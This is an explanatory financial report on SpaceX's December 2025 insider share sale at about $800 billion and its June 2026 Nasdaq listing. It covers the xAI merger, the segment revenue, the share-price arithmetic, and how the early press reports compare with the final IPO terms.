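# SpaceX's $800 billion valuation and its search for a bank to lead its IPO

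## SpaceX in late 2025 and the steps to a stock market listing

Space Exploration Technologies Corp., or SpaceX, is an American company that flies rockets and sells internet service from its own satellites. Elon Musk founded it in 2002 and runs it as chief executive. In December 2025 SpaceX let employees and early investors sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $800 billion, and its finance chief told shareholders that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2026. By January the press was reporting that SpaceX was lining up banks to lead the listing. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on June 12, 2026.

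In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. The accounts SpaceX later published cover the merged business, so anyone judging the December price first has to separate SpaceX's original business from xAI's.

### Rockets, satellites and their revenue

SpaceX's first business was launch. Its Falcon 9 rocket, in service since 2010, carries satellites, cargo and astronauts, and the lower stage returns and lands so that SpaceX can reuse it. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document from June 2026, SpaceX reported about 620 Falcon 9 launches by the end of March, with a success rate above 99%. It also said it had launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, counting its own satellites as well as its customers'. The US government relied heavily on SpaceX, which in 2025 flew 11 of 12 medium and heavy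 national security missions and all five US crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station.

Cheap launches allowed SpaceX to build Starlink, its internet service, which opened to customers in 2020. By March 2026 it had about 10.3 million subscribers and 9,600 satellites, roughly three quarters of all active maneuverable satellites. Starlink grew fast, but later than planned. SpaceX had once projected $12 billion of revenue for 2022, and Starlink took in $1.4 billion that year (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says at SpaceX ‘we never think about the quarter’*). The connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, did not come close to $12 billion until 2025.

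Starship was still in testing. SpaceX wants this much larger rocket to be fully reusable and to carry 100 metric tons, and its plans for bigger Starlink satellites depend on it. According to Reuters' *The road to SpaceX's juggernaut IPO* (2026), one Starship vehicle broke up in space in January 2025 and another exploded during a ground test in June. SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025. In June 2026, it expected Starship to deliver its first payload to orbit in the second half of that year.

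The June 2026 document splits 2025 as follows. The subtotal for the two older businesses is simple addition.

| 2025, in $ millions | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space (launch, spacecraft, Starship) | 4,086 | −657 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11,387 | 4,423 |
| The two together | 15,473 | 3,766 |
| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 |
| Total | 18,674 | −2,589 |

When insiders were selling shares in December, SpaceX had annual revenue of about $15.5 billion, with $4.1 billion from space and $11.4 billion from connectivity. The $18.7 billion in most later coverage also includes the AI segment, which holds xAI and its Grok models, the social network X (formerly Twitter), and the sale of processing capacity for training and running AI models. SpaceX did not own any of these businesses in 2025. It restated its past accounts as if it had, because Musk controlled the companies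 on both sides of the merger, which made it a combination of businesses under common control for accounting purposes.

The restatement adds about a fifth to revenue, but it turns the two older businesses' combined operating profit of nearly $3.8 billion into an operating loss of $2.6 billion for the merged company. The 2025 net loss of $4.9 billion quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) also covers the whole merged business, so it does not show how SpaceX was doing when it priced the December sale.

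Bloomberg's *Musk Would Almost Be Instant Trillionaire From Giant SpaceX IPO* (2025) put Musk's stake at more than $625 billion if SpaceX were worth $1.5 trillion, which implies that he owned about 42% of the company. He was also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Under the share structure that SpaceX set out for the listing, his Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the Class A shares on sale to the public, which lets him decide any shareholder vote and choose the board.

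### Why Musk had kept it private

Musk had not always opposed an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. In February 2012 he was considering one for the following year, according to Advanced Television's *SpaceX planning IPO* (2012). By June 2013 he had changed his mind. He wrote in a Twitter post, reproduced by The Next Web, that an IPO was possible only in the "very long term", once his planned Mars transporter was flying regularly.

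Musk gave his reasons the next day in an email to staff, which GuruFocus' *I am a better investor because I am a businessman* reprints from Ashlee Vance's biography of him. His main argument was that if being public made a settlement on Mars less likely, SpaceX should stay private until Mars was secure. He also argued that a swinging share price distracts engineers, that class-action lawyers sue whenever the price drops, and that the market punishes a launch that slips a few weeks from one quarter into the next. Such delays were a serious concern in 2013 because Musk reckoned that SpaceX needed about twelve flights a year, or three a quarter, to earn a 10% profit, so a single delay could remove a third of a quarter's launches.

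In the email, Musk made an exception for Tesla and SolarCity, his two listed companies. He wrote that they "didn't have any choice" but to go public because they needed to raise a lot of equity and their private ownership structures were becoming unwieldy. He also told staff that he was open to reconsidering.

Meanwhile, employees needed a way to sell their shares. Musk promised sales roughly twice a year, at about the price the shares would fetch in a calm public market. He wanted the price to rise steadily and never drop below the last round. In 2013 he expected $30 to $35 a share, or $4 billion to $5 billion for the company. The December 2025 sale was part of the same system, which still held sales twice a year, according to *SpaceX sets $800 billion valuation, confirms 2026 IPO plans* (Grush and Ludlow, 2025). Because management hoped never to lower the price, and doubters could not sell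 against it every day, it is weaker evidence of value than a public market price.

Musk held this position for a decade, though his condition for listing changed. In August 2018, when he wanted to take Tesla private, he told its staff that SpaceX was far more efficient, largely because it was privately held. In the same email, Tesla's *Trial Exhibit 0503* (2018), he said a return to public markets would probably make sense for Tesla once growth was slower and more predictable. When someone reposted the 2013 memo in 2021, he replied that "a lot has happened in 8 years", according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Replies to Tweet on SpaceX Staying Private* (2021). In December 2023, discussing a separate Starlink listing, he told an interviewer that going public was not worth it without "an extremely stable and predictable revenue stream", as Mollman reported. He still complained about lawsuits and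 short-sighted analysts, but acknowledged that a listing makes it easier to raise capital.

By December 2025 SpaceX was not close to meeting the Mars condition. Whether it had met the revenue condition is less clear. Connectivity revenue grew by half in 2025, which is hardly stable in the ordinary sense, but millions of monthly subscriptions do not depend on a launch date the way the company's income did in 2013.

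### From insider sale to first trade

The usual order for a company in SpaceX's position is insider sale, choice of banks, confidential filing, public filing, investor meetings, pricing, first trade.

The insider sale is a secondary share sale, which is legally separate from an IPO. Existing holders sell their shares and receive the buyers' money, so the company raises no new capital. SpaceX organizes these sales as tender offers, in which eligible holders may sell at one fixed price during a set period. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, however few are sold. In December the price was $421. SpaceX split every share into five on May 4, 2026, and now restates earlier prices in its filings, so the December price to compare with the listing price is the split-adjusted $84.20.

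The company next chooses its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares in an IPO and take on part of the risk. Banks pitch for these roles in a contest that bankers call a bake-off. The best role is "lead left", which goes to the bank that coordinates the offering and whose name appears first, at the top left of the prospectus cover.

The company then files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, the document that investors read before buying. It covers the company's audited accounts, the risks and the planned use of the money raised. SpaceX's prospectus also includes an estimate of its total addressable market, the total yearly revenue available in the markets it wants to serve. SEC staff check the S-1 for missing or unclear disclosure and send comments, and the company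 revises the filing. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, so an optimistic market estimate can pass review without the SEC's endorsement.

A company can go through the first rounds of this review confidentially. Congress opened confidential filing to smaller "emerging growth" companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to all IPO candidates in 2017, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). SpaceX needed the extension because its revenue is above the $1.235 billion cutoff for emerging growth companies. Since March 2025, a company can also leave its underwriters' names out of its first draft. According to Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025), the review can now begin before a company has formally hired its banks, so the second and third steps may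 overlap.

The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company to publish its S-1 and its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, when the company and its banks present the offering to investors. SpaceX waited the minimum 15 days, publishing its filings on May 20 and opening the roadshow on June 4, the date of its press release *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

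During a roadshow, the banks normally build an order book, a list of how many shares each investor wants and at what price. They use it to recommend a price, and the company decides. The banks have conflicting interests, because a higher price usually raises their fee but a lower one pleases the clients they are selling to. Unusually, SpaceX named its expected price, $135, before the roadshow began, in the June 3 version of its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). It confirmed that price on June 11 in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

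Trading can start once the SEC has declared the registration effective and the company has set the price. At first, most of the shares available to trade are those sold in the IPO, because existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, a period (typically 180 days) in which they may not sell. The limited supply can push the price up early on, and the end of the lock-up can push it down. Once listed, the company also has to publish quarterly results, which Musk had spent ten years avoiding.

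### The timeline and its sources

The first December reports relied on unnamed sources. On December 5, the Wall Street Journal reported talks on a share sale that would value SpaceX at $800 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Pursue Share Sale at $800 Billion Valuation* (2025) relayed the report but noted that Bloomberg could not immediately verify it. The same day, The Information's *SpaceX Tells Investors It’s Aiming For 2026 IPO* (2025) reported that the company was targeting the second half of 2026. A day later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Eyes Record $800 Billion Valuation in Insider Share Sale* (2025) cited Bloomberg's own sources, who put the valuation at "as much as" $800 billion and said the details could still change.

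Reports on the size of the IPO varied. Reuters put it at more than $25 billion, as Palyekar recounted on December 10, while Bloomberg put it at significantly more than $30 billion. Musk publicly replied that day to Eric Berger, an Ars Technica space journalist who had written about why SpaceX was going public soon: "As usual, Eric is accurate." His reply supports the reports that SpaceX planned to list, but it doesn't confirm either figure.

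The letter that Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, sent to shareholders on December 12 is a much firmer source. Bloomberg saw it, and RTHK's *SpaceX 'has given green light for insider share sale'* (2025) also describes it. The $421 price comes from this letter, which also said that IPO money would fund more Starship flights, a moon base, and orbital data centers, which are solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. Johnsen wrote that the IPO's timing and valuation were uncertain and that SpaceX might not go ahead at all, so the word "confirms" in the headline of Grush and Ludlow's article considerably overstates his position. The press had reported the $1.5 trillion target that circulated that week before he wrote the letter.

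In April, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) and Reuters' *SpaceX registers to take rocket maker public in blockbuster IPO, source says* (2026) again relied on unnamed people, this time to report the confidential filing. The SEC requires companies to publish their drafts, so anyone can now check these reports against an amended version of the filing, SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). The revenue figures for 2025 also come from filings, and nobody outside the company could have checked them in December.

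| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | Reports of an insider sale at $800 billion and a 2026 IPO | Unnamed sources, via Bloomberg; also The Information |
| December 9 | Reports that the IPO would raise more than $25 billion | Press reports, via Palyekar |
| December 10 | Musk endorses Berger's article on a listing | His own public post |
| December 12 | Johnsen tells shareholders the sale price and the possible IPO | Company letter, via Grush and Ludlow |
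| January 2026 | SpaceX lines up banks | Press reports |
| February 2 | The xAI merger takes effect | Filing by SpaceX |
| April 1 | SpaceX files confidentially for an IPO | Unnamed sources, via Bloomberg; later a published draft by SpaceX |
| May 4 | Five-for-one share split | Filing by SpaceX |
| May 20 | SpaceX publishes its S-1 | Public filing, reported by Axios |
| June 3 | SpaceX names its expected price | Filing by SpaceX |
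| June 4 | The roadshow opens | Announcement by SpaceX |
| June 11 | SpaceX sets the final price | Announcement by SpaceX |
| June 12 | First trade on Nasdaq, under the symbol SPCX | Date announced the day before by SpaceX |

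## How the December 2025 share sale set a value of $800 billion

SpaceX's directors discussed the terms of the sale on December 4 at Starbase, the company's launch and factory site in Texas. On December 12, Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told shareholders that the price would be $421 a share. That price values SpaceX at about $800 billion, twice its July valuation.

At most 0.3% of those shares could change hands in the sale. The $800 billion valuation applies the price from that small trade to the whole company, so it matters a good deal who the buyers were and how SpaceX arrived at the price.

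### From the board meeting to the letter

The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times first reported the $800 billion target. Bloomberg followed on December 6 with *SpaceX to offer insider shares at record-setting $800 billion valuation* (Ludlow, Grush and colleagues, 2025). Several of its sources put the value at up to $800 billion, while another had heard of a price above $400 a share, which would mean $750 billion to $800 billion. Some of these people said the terms could still change depending on interest from sellers and buyers, which suggests that SpaceX was still gauging demand.

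Musk replied on X that Saturday. He denied that SpaceX was raising money at an $800 billion valuation, and wrote that it had been cash flow positive for many years and did "periodic stock buybacks twice a year" so that employees and investors could sell. He was denying a fundraising, which is different from an insider sale, and Ludlow and colleagues pointed out in the same article that he had not addressed the insider sale. Johnsen's letter, six days after Musk's post, confirmed the sale and a price in line with the reports.

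Musk's claim about cash looks plausible for 2025, though only just. Adding depreciation, share-based pay and a small write-off, none of which used cash, to the rocket and Starlink businesses' $3.8 billion operating profit gives about $7.8 billion, while capital spending on the two businesses was $8.0 billion. Customers' advance payments probably closed the gap. The merged company's deferred revenue, which comes mainly from launch and Starlink contracts, rose by $1.9 billion over the year. This rough sum leaves out tax, interest and smaller items, but it does suggest that SpaceX could run its existing businesses without new money. (It had still raised some in July, alongside that month's share sale.)

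A Reuters report carried by the Indian news site Storyboard18 (2025) gives the fullest account of the letter's terms. SpaceX had approved a plan under which it, along with new and existing investors, could buy up to $2.56 billion of stock from eligible shareholders at $421 a share.

### Who could sell, and who was buying

The reports do not define "eligible", but the rules SpaceX later disclosed for its earlier buybacks give some idea of what it meant. SpaceX had bought only shares held for more than six months, mostly from current and former employees. In 2024 it also bought from other existing shareholders. According to Grush and Ludlow, holders could use the twice-yearly sales to buy more shares as well as to sell.

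An outside investor's purchase of the shares leaves SpaceX's finances unchanged, but when SpaceX buys them itself, it spends cash and cancels the shares. The December sale therefore raised no money for SpaceX and could have left it with less.

SpaceX's own purchases are also poor evidence of value, because the company set the price it paid. When SpaceX later disclosed its buybacks, it did not list the December sale separately. It spent $522 million on buybacks in 2025, $508 million of it in the first quarter, so it can have paid for almost none of the December stock before the year ended. It spent another $1.93 billion in the first quarter of 2026, not counting what it paid xAI staff in the merger. If all of that went to the December sale, SpaceX supplied three quarters of the $2.56 billion maximum. The real proportion was probably lower, because SpaceX described these purchases as a number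 of unrelated transactions. Even so, the disclosures don't establish that outsiders bought most of the stock.

Musk, who controlled SpaceX, was also one of the largest buyers of employees' stock in 2025. His trust bought $1.42 billion of common stock from current and former employees that year. SpaceX gave neither the dates nor the price, so these purchases may have been unrelated to the December sale.

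### The arithmetic

At $421 a share, a valuation of $800 billion implies about 1.9 billion shares. The $2.56 billion that buyers could spend in the sale would buy about 6.1 million shares at that price, or 0.32% of the total. A one-dollar change in the share price would have changed the valuation by about $1.9 billion.

In July 2025, the share price was $212 and the valuation was $400 billion, which also implies about 1.9 billion shares. Because the number of shares hardly changed between the two sales, nearly all of the increase in valuation came from the share price, which rose 99% in five months.

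Adjusted for the split of May 2026, the July price becomes $42.40 and the December price $84.20, and the implied number of shares rises to about 9.5 billion. The split doesn't change the valuation, but it does affect price comparisons. The $135 IPO price was 60% higher than the adjusted December price, though comparing it with the unadjusted $421 would suggest that the shares had lost two thirds of their value.

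SpaceX's later share counts provide a check on the 9.5 billion figure. At the end of March 2026, it had 5.8 billion common shares, plus preferred shares that could convert into another 6.7 billion. About 2.2 billion of these came from the xAI merger, and 1.3 billion were restricted shares that the board had granted to Musk since January. Without those two groups, SpaceX had about 9.0 billion shares, worth roughly $760 billion at the December price. Adding about 500 million employee stock options brings the total to $800 billion. The $800 billion valuation therefore seems to include shares that employees had the right to buy but had not yet bought. The choice of whether to count them may also explain why Bloomberg's source gave a range starting at $750 billion.

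Preferred shares do little to inflate SpaceX's $800 billion valuation, though they are a common reason to doubt private valuations. A startup's latest investors often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before common shareholders. Valuing the whole company at the price of those shares treats every common share as if it had the same protection. At SpaceX, preferred holders could claim only $6.5 billion ahead of common shareholders, less than 1% of $800 billion.

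Grush and Ludlow counted the sale as breaking the record valuation for a private company, OpenAI's $500 billion. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, still ranked SpaceX second at the time, according to Storyboard18.

### The EchoStar check

EchoStar, a satellite television and wireless company, had agreed in September 2025 to sell SpaceX about $17 billion of spectrum, meaning licenses to use particular radio frequencies. SpaceX would pay partly in its own shares, valued at a fixed $212 each. On November 5, the two companies added another $2.6 billion of spectrum to the deal. The cash part stayed at up to $8.5 billion, so SpaceX would pay for the addition entirely in shares, still valued at $212 each.

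That was 37 days before Johnsen's letter. Under the amended terms, EchoStar is due about 52.4 million pre-split shares, which the contract values at $11.1 billion. At $421 each, they would be worth $22 billion. Ludlow and colleagues noted that EchoStar's own shares rose as much as 18% on the first reports of the sale.

SpaceX's negotiations with EchoStar, an outside company, give reason to question the December price. Five weeks before the sale, with billions of dollars at stake, the two companies were still valuing each SpaceX share at half that price.

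The gap between $212 and the December price could have innocent explanations. EchoStar does not expect to receive the shares until about November 30, 2027, and the deal needs regulators' approval, so some discount would be reasonable. Both sides may also have known that $212 was out of date and allowed for it elsewhere. A seller can accept a lower stated price for its spectrum if it expects the stock to be worth more than the contract states. But in that case SpaceX was paying a good deal more than $19.6 billion for the spectrum, and the official share price was misleading in November. If both sides did believe in $212, five weeks of ordinary business do not adequately explain the December price.

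SpaceX's later results do not explain why its share price doubled between July and December. Revenue from launch and Starlink was $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, averaged $4.0 billion over the next three quarters, and was $3.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is decent growth over the year, but revenue did not double between July and December. Either buyers had become much more hopeful about the future, or the July price had been too low.

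### A price that moves in steps

SpaceX's share price stays the same until the company resets it, unlike a listed company's, which moves up and down. The table shows the values that SpaceX used in its dealings and accounts over nine months, before and after adjustment for the split.

| Date | Use of the price | Before the split | Split-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2025 | Employee stock options | $185 | $37.00 |
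| July 2025 | Fundraising and share sale | $212 | $42.40 |
| October 20, 2025 | Employee stock options | $212 | $42.40 |
| November 5, 2025 | Amended EchoStar deal | $212 | $42.40 |
| December 12, 2025 | Insider share sale | $421 | $84.20 |
| January 13, 2026 | Accounting value of Musk's share award | about $480 | $95.92 |
| February 2, 2026 | xAI merger | about $527 | $105.32 |

The October figure came from an outside appraisal, which US tax rules give private companies a strong reason to get before they grant stock options. It matched the July sale price to the cent, most likely because the appraiser adopted the price of the last transaction, so it probably isn't independent support for that price.

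When a share price stays fixed for months, options granted just before it rises can quickly become valuable. On October 20, the board granted Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, 3.5 million options with an exercise price of $42.40. Less than eight weeks later, at the December price, the shares were worth $148 million more than she would have to pay for them, although none of the options vest before September 2027.

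The year-end accounts also follow the sale price. SpaceX calculated that employees had a paper profit of $30.3 billion at the end of December on 398 million exercisable options with an average exercise price of $8.31. That implies a share value of about $84.60, within 1% of the sale price.

Mutual funds have also relied on these sales. The Information has reported that Fidelity, whose funds hold SpaceX stock, raised its valuations of the company in line with what investors were paying for the shares, probably in employee sales that SpaceX coordinated. This is sensible when a fund has no better price to use, but a fund's valuation, an option appraisal and a set of accounts can then all match because they are based on the same small sale.

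The two 2026 figures are harder to interpret. The January one comes from a large award of restricted shares to Musk, which vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and settles a million people on Mars. SpaceX valued these shares at up to $95.92 each. A share that Musk might never receive cannot be worth more than one he could sell freely, so SpaceX must have valued an ordinary share at $95.92 or more. But it prepared the accounts containing this estimate in the spring, so hindsight may have influenced it.

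The February figure comes from the merger terms. SpaceX gave 0.1433 of a pre-split share for each xAI share, or $75.46 in cash to eligible xAI staff who preferred it. If the two offers were equal in value, a SpaceX share was worth about $527, a quarter more than the $421 paid in the December sale 52 days earlier. The December price was not set on an open market, and neither was this one, since Musk controlled both companies.

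### What the December price proves

The case for taking the $421 price seriously is that people paid it, and the outside investors among them stood to lose money if it was too high. That makes their purchases better evidence than an analyst's estimate or an anonymous remark to a reporter. SpaceX also has to go back to many of the same people every six months. Investors who feel they overpaid can skip the next sale, and employees who expect to cash out twice a year would soon notice if the buyers stopped coming. SpaceX therefore has some reason not to set a price it can't sustain.

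But a fixed price set by the company reveals much less than an auction would. Holders could sell at $421 or keep their shares, and investors could buy at $421 or stay out, so the sale could not show whether any holder would have accepted $350 or any investor would have paid $500. Knowing how much stock holders offered and how much investors wanted would help, but the published terms give only the $2.56 billion ceiling.

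The small size of the sale is a more serious weakness. SpaceX needed buyers for only 0.32% of the company, and it could buy some of the shares itself. Ludlow and colleagues calculated that selling 5% at the same valuation would require $40 billion from investors, nearly sixteen times the December limit. Even Saudi Aramco, whose record 2019 listing offered an unusually small stake, sold 1.5%. A few of the most enthusiastic investors may well pay $421 each for a few million shares, even if selling another $40 billion of shares would require a lower price.

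Outsiders also had no public accounts in December to help them judge whether the price was sensible, though the buyers may have seen private figures. SpaceX finished its 2025 accounts on March 30, 2026, and published them on May 20.

The sale is good evidence that small blocks of SpaceX stock could change hands at about $421 a share in December, but weak evidence that the whole company was worth $800 billion. The prospect of a listing makes that evidence weaker still, because an investor who believed the reports of a $1.5 trillion listing could pay $421 without thinking the business was worth $800 billion, expecting to sell for more on the public market a few months later.

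## Deciding whether, when and how to list

Ludlow and Johnson reported in *SpaceX to pursue 2026 IPO raising far above US$30 bil* that Musk and the board had worked on the listing, including whom to hire and how to spend the money it would raise, while they settled the terms of the insider sale. One of their sources said SpaceX had chosen the new share price to reset its value ahead of an IPO. If so, the $800 billion valuation was partly a step toward an IPO target nearly twice as high.

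### What the press reported

The first reports gave few details beyond the timing. The Information reported on December 5, 2025, that SpaceX was aiming to list the whole company, including Starlink, in the second half of 2026, according to The Standard's *SpaceX tells investors it is targeting late 2026 IPO the Information*. A day later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Eyes Record $800 Billion Valuation in Sale (1)* (2025) gave late 2026 as the earliest date.

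On December 9, Ludlow and Johnson reported for Bloomberg that SpaceX wanted to raise significantly more than $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. They expected the listing in mid-to-late 2026, though one source said it could slip into 2027. RTÉ's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to raise over $25 billion in blockbuster 2026 IPO* cites a Reuters source who gave lower figures, more than $25 billion at a valuation of over $1 trillion, and a narrower window of June or July. The two reports don't strictly conflict, because the Reuters figures are minimums.

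Neither Musk nor Johnsen settled the figures that week. The Standard's *Musk hints at possible SpaceX IPO in X post after media reports* reasonably treats Musk's December 10 reply to the journalist Eric Berger as a hint. Grush and Ludlow reported that Johnsen's December 12 letter left open the timing, the valuation and even whether SpaceX would list. *A SpaceX IPO could be the largest public offering of all time* (Mathews, 2025) quotes him as calling it "highly uncertain" whether and when an IPO would happen.

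Johnsen had nevertheless been holding calls with existing investors since December about a mid-2026 listing, the Financial Times reported on January 28. SpaceX was now considering listing in mid-June and raising up to $50 billion, still at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to China Daily's *SpaceX weighs June 2026 IPO at $1.5t valuation, FT says* (2026). Six days earlier, in a report on the banks, Reuters had repeated its December figure of more than $25 billion and warned that the plans depended on market conditions (Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX lines up four Wall Street banks* (2026)).

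### Staying private, or listing only Starlink

SpaceX could have stayed private. Going public was once the obvious choice for ambitious startups, but private investors now put up very large sums, according to The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*. Staying private had also spared Musk some trouble. Mathews points out that investors drove down Tesla's share price when he went to work in the White House in 2025, while SpaceX's valuation rose. She also considered only one of SpaceX's six directors, the Google executive Donald Harrison, truly independent, and public shareholders might challenge the board's lack of independence in court.

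The twice-yearly insider sales bring SpaceX no new money, so it would have needed private fundraising as well. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Mathews that SpaceX had "effectively hit the ceiling of what private markets can support". He compared the $2 trillion to $3 trillion waiting to go into private companies with the $100 trillion to $150 trillion invested in shares worldwide. By PitchBook's count, SpaceX had raised just over $10 billion since 2002, so an IPO of $30 billion would raise about three times as much at once.

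Javaheri probably set the ceiling too low. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that SpaceX, xAI and X together took in a net $26.4 billion from loans and share sales in 2025, when all three were private. That is about what Reuters expected the IPO to raise. His comparison is also uneven, because the smaller sum is spare cash, while most of the larger one is already invested in other companies' shares, which investors would have to sell to buy SpaceX's. Private investors might well have supplied another $25 billion, though raising $75 billion from them would have been much harder.

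SpaceX could also have listed only Starlink. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, first suggested it in 2020, and Musk said that year it could happen once Starlink's revenue growth was smooth and predictable. In 2024 Johnsen still placed it "in the years to come". Public investors would have bought the profitable subscription business, and Musk could have kept Starship and his Mars plans private.

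SpaceX was relying on Starlink's profits to help pay for Starship, and if it had listed Starlink separately, outside shareholders would have had a claim on those profits. Starlink also depends on SpaceX's rockets, so two companies under Musk's control would have had to agree on a price for every launch. Starlink's other shareholders could have sued if they thought it was paying too much. Ludlow and Johnson do not say why SpaceX dropped the idea, but listing the whole company avoids both problems.

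### Listing without an ordinary IPO

In a direct listing, a company lists its existing shares on an exchange and shareholders sell them directly to the public. *The SpaceX IPO Isn't Even Official* (Shanthi M, 2025) describes this as cheaper and quicker than an IPO, with no lock-up to stop insiders from selling. However, a direct listing usually raises no money for the company.

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged SpaceX to choose a direct listing, according to TBPN Digest's *SpaceX initiates bank bake-off for 2026 IPO, Bill Gurley urges direct listing* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. His main complaint about IPOs is underpricing. If banks set the price below what investors would have paid, the buyers make a quick profit at the company's expense. In a $75 billion sale to investors who would have paid 10% more, the company gives up $7.5 billion. Gurley also argued that a fair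 price attracts long-term owners instead of traders chasing a first-day jump. The digest uses the design software company Figma as its example, which is odd because Figma held an IPO and its shares jumped immediately.

Gurley's advice would suit a company that only wants to let its shareholders sell, but Johnsen wrote in his letter that an IPO would pay for new projects. SpaceX could have listed directly and sold new shares later, but it would have had to wait for the money and accept the market price at that time.

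Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager, publicly proposed that SpaceX merge with Pershing Square SPARC Holdings, a shell company his firm had set up to take another business public. Tesla's shareholders would receive rights to buy into SpaceX at a fixed price, which they could instead sell for cash. Ackman's firm would commit $4 billion, SpaceX would pay no underwriting fees, and the two sides could sign a deal within 45 days. Daniel Loeb, a rival fund manager, replied with an offer to merge SpaceX with a London-listed reinsurer.

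Ackman's offer was less attractive than it looked. His $4 billion was a small part of what SpaceX wanted, and the rest would have depended on holders exercising their rights. He also cited typical IPO fees of 3% to 7%, or $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion on a $75 billion sale. SpaceX expected to keep $74.4 billion after fees and expenses, which put the cost of its IPO at about $0.6 billion, less than 1% of the sale.

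An ordinary IPO brings in a large sum on a known date, and Scientific American pointed out that a listed company can return to the market for more. Musk could list and keep control, since he would hold 82.4% of the votes afterward. Nasdaq doesn't require an independent majority on the board of a company with a controlling shareholder. SpaceX said it would use such exemptions, although Javaheri had expected it to add several independent directors before listing. Musk would still face quarterly results and shareholder lawsuits, two of his main objections in 2013.

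### Why SpaceX needed the money, and why in 2026

Reuters attributed the listing largely to Starlink's rapid growth. People familiar with Musk's thinking told the Financial Times that SpaceX's rising valuation and Starlink's success had changed his mind. These reasons explain why SpaceX could list on good terms, but not why Musk would accept the drawbacks he had long avoided.

Mathews offered a better explanation. She reasoned that SpaceX must have wanted capital for its next projects, because it was profitable and its directors were unlikely to be pressing Musk for a chance to cash out. She noted in December that nobody yet knew how many of the shares in an IPO would come from SpaceX itself. SpaceX ended up issuing all of them, so the buyers' money went to the company, apart from the banks' fees and other costs. If Musk's main aim had been to let early investors out, some of them would probably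 have sold shares in the offering.

SpaceX's need for new money became much more urgent after December. At the time, its rocket and Starlink businesses were roughly paying for themselves, and it could have delayed the Starship flights, moon base and orbital data centers it wanted the money for. Then it bought xAI, which was already spending heavily. In the first quarter of 2026, the merged company generated $1.0 billion of cash from operations and spent $10.1 billion on capital projects, including $7.7 billion for AI.

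SpaceX's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in those three months, and its debt stood at $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At the same rates of operating cash flow and capital spending, the remaining cash would have lasted about five months without new borrowing. SpaceX also owed $20 billion on a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) said it might use some of the IPO money to refinance that loan. By June, Fortune (2026) could reasonably write that SpaceX's plans had grown beyond what its finances could support.

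The prospect of expensive new projects was probably the deciding factor in December. By spring, xAI's spending had made a listing hard to postpone, though SpaceX could still have borrowed more or spent less.

Market conditions also favored listing in 2026. RTÉ reported that the US IPO market had revived in 2025 after three slow years. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly considering listings too, and all three companies would be seeking tens of billions of dollars from many of the same investors, which gave SpaceX a reason to go first. According to TBPN Digest, SpaceX needed less preparation than most startups because a decade of government contracts had already forced it to build strict financial controls.

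### The final terms

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, for a total of $75.0 billion. The prospectus for European retail investors allowed for a price of up to $162, but SpaceX kept to $135 on June 11, and trading began the next day. At that price, the 13.08 billion shares outstanding after the sale were worth about $1.77 trillion, and the public received 4.2% of them.

The underwriters had 30 days to buy up to 15% more shares from SpaceX at the IPO price. By June 15 they had bought all of these extra shares, which raised the total to 638,888,888 shares and $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts the gross proceeds at $85.7 billion, but the prospectus gives that figure as the proceeds after fees and expenses.

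Sources also differ on how much the previous record holder, Saudi Aramco, raised in its 2019 IPO. *Elon Musk's SpaceX aiming to raise $75bn in record IPO* (Ford, 2026) gives $25.6 billion, while *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO plans reveal blockbuster spending on rockets and AI* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives $29 billion, which includes Aramco's own extra shares. SpaceX raised nearly three times as much on either measure.

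SpaceX held the record for the largest IPO for five months, until Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Anthropic's base offering was about $81 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX's $86.25 billion total includes extra shares sold beyond the base offering, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's figure.

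### How the early reports compare with the outcome

The table adds two later reports to show when the expected size changed.

| Report | Amount | Valuation | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, December 5, via The Standard | – | – | Second half of 2026 | Less than three weeks too late |
| Bloomberg, December 6 | – | – | Late 2026 at the earliest | Months too late |
| Ludlow and Johnson, December 9 | Well over $30 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Mid-to-late 2026, or 2027 | Date range right; amount and valuation low |
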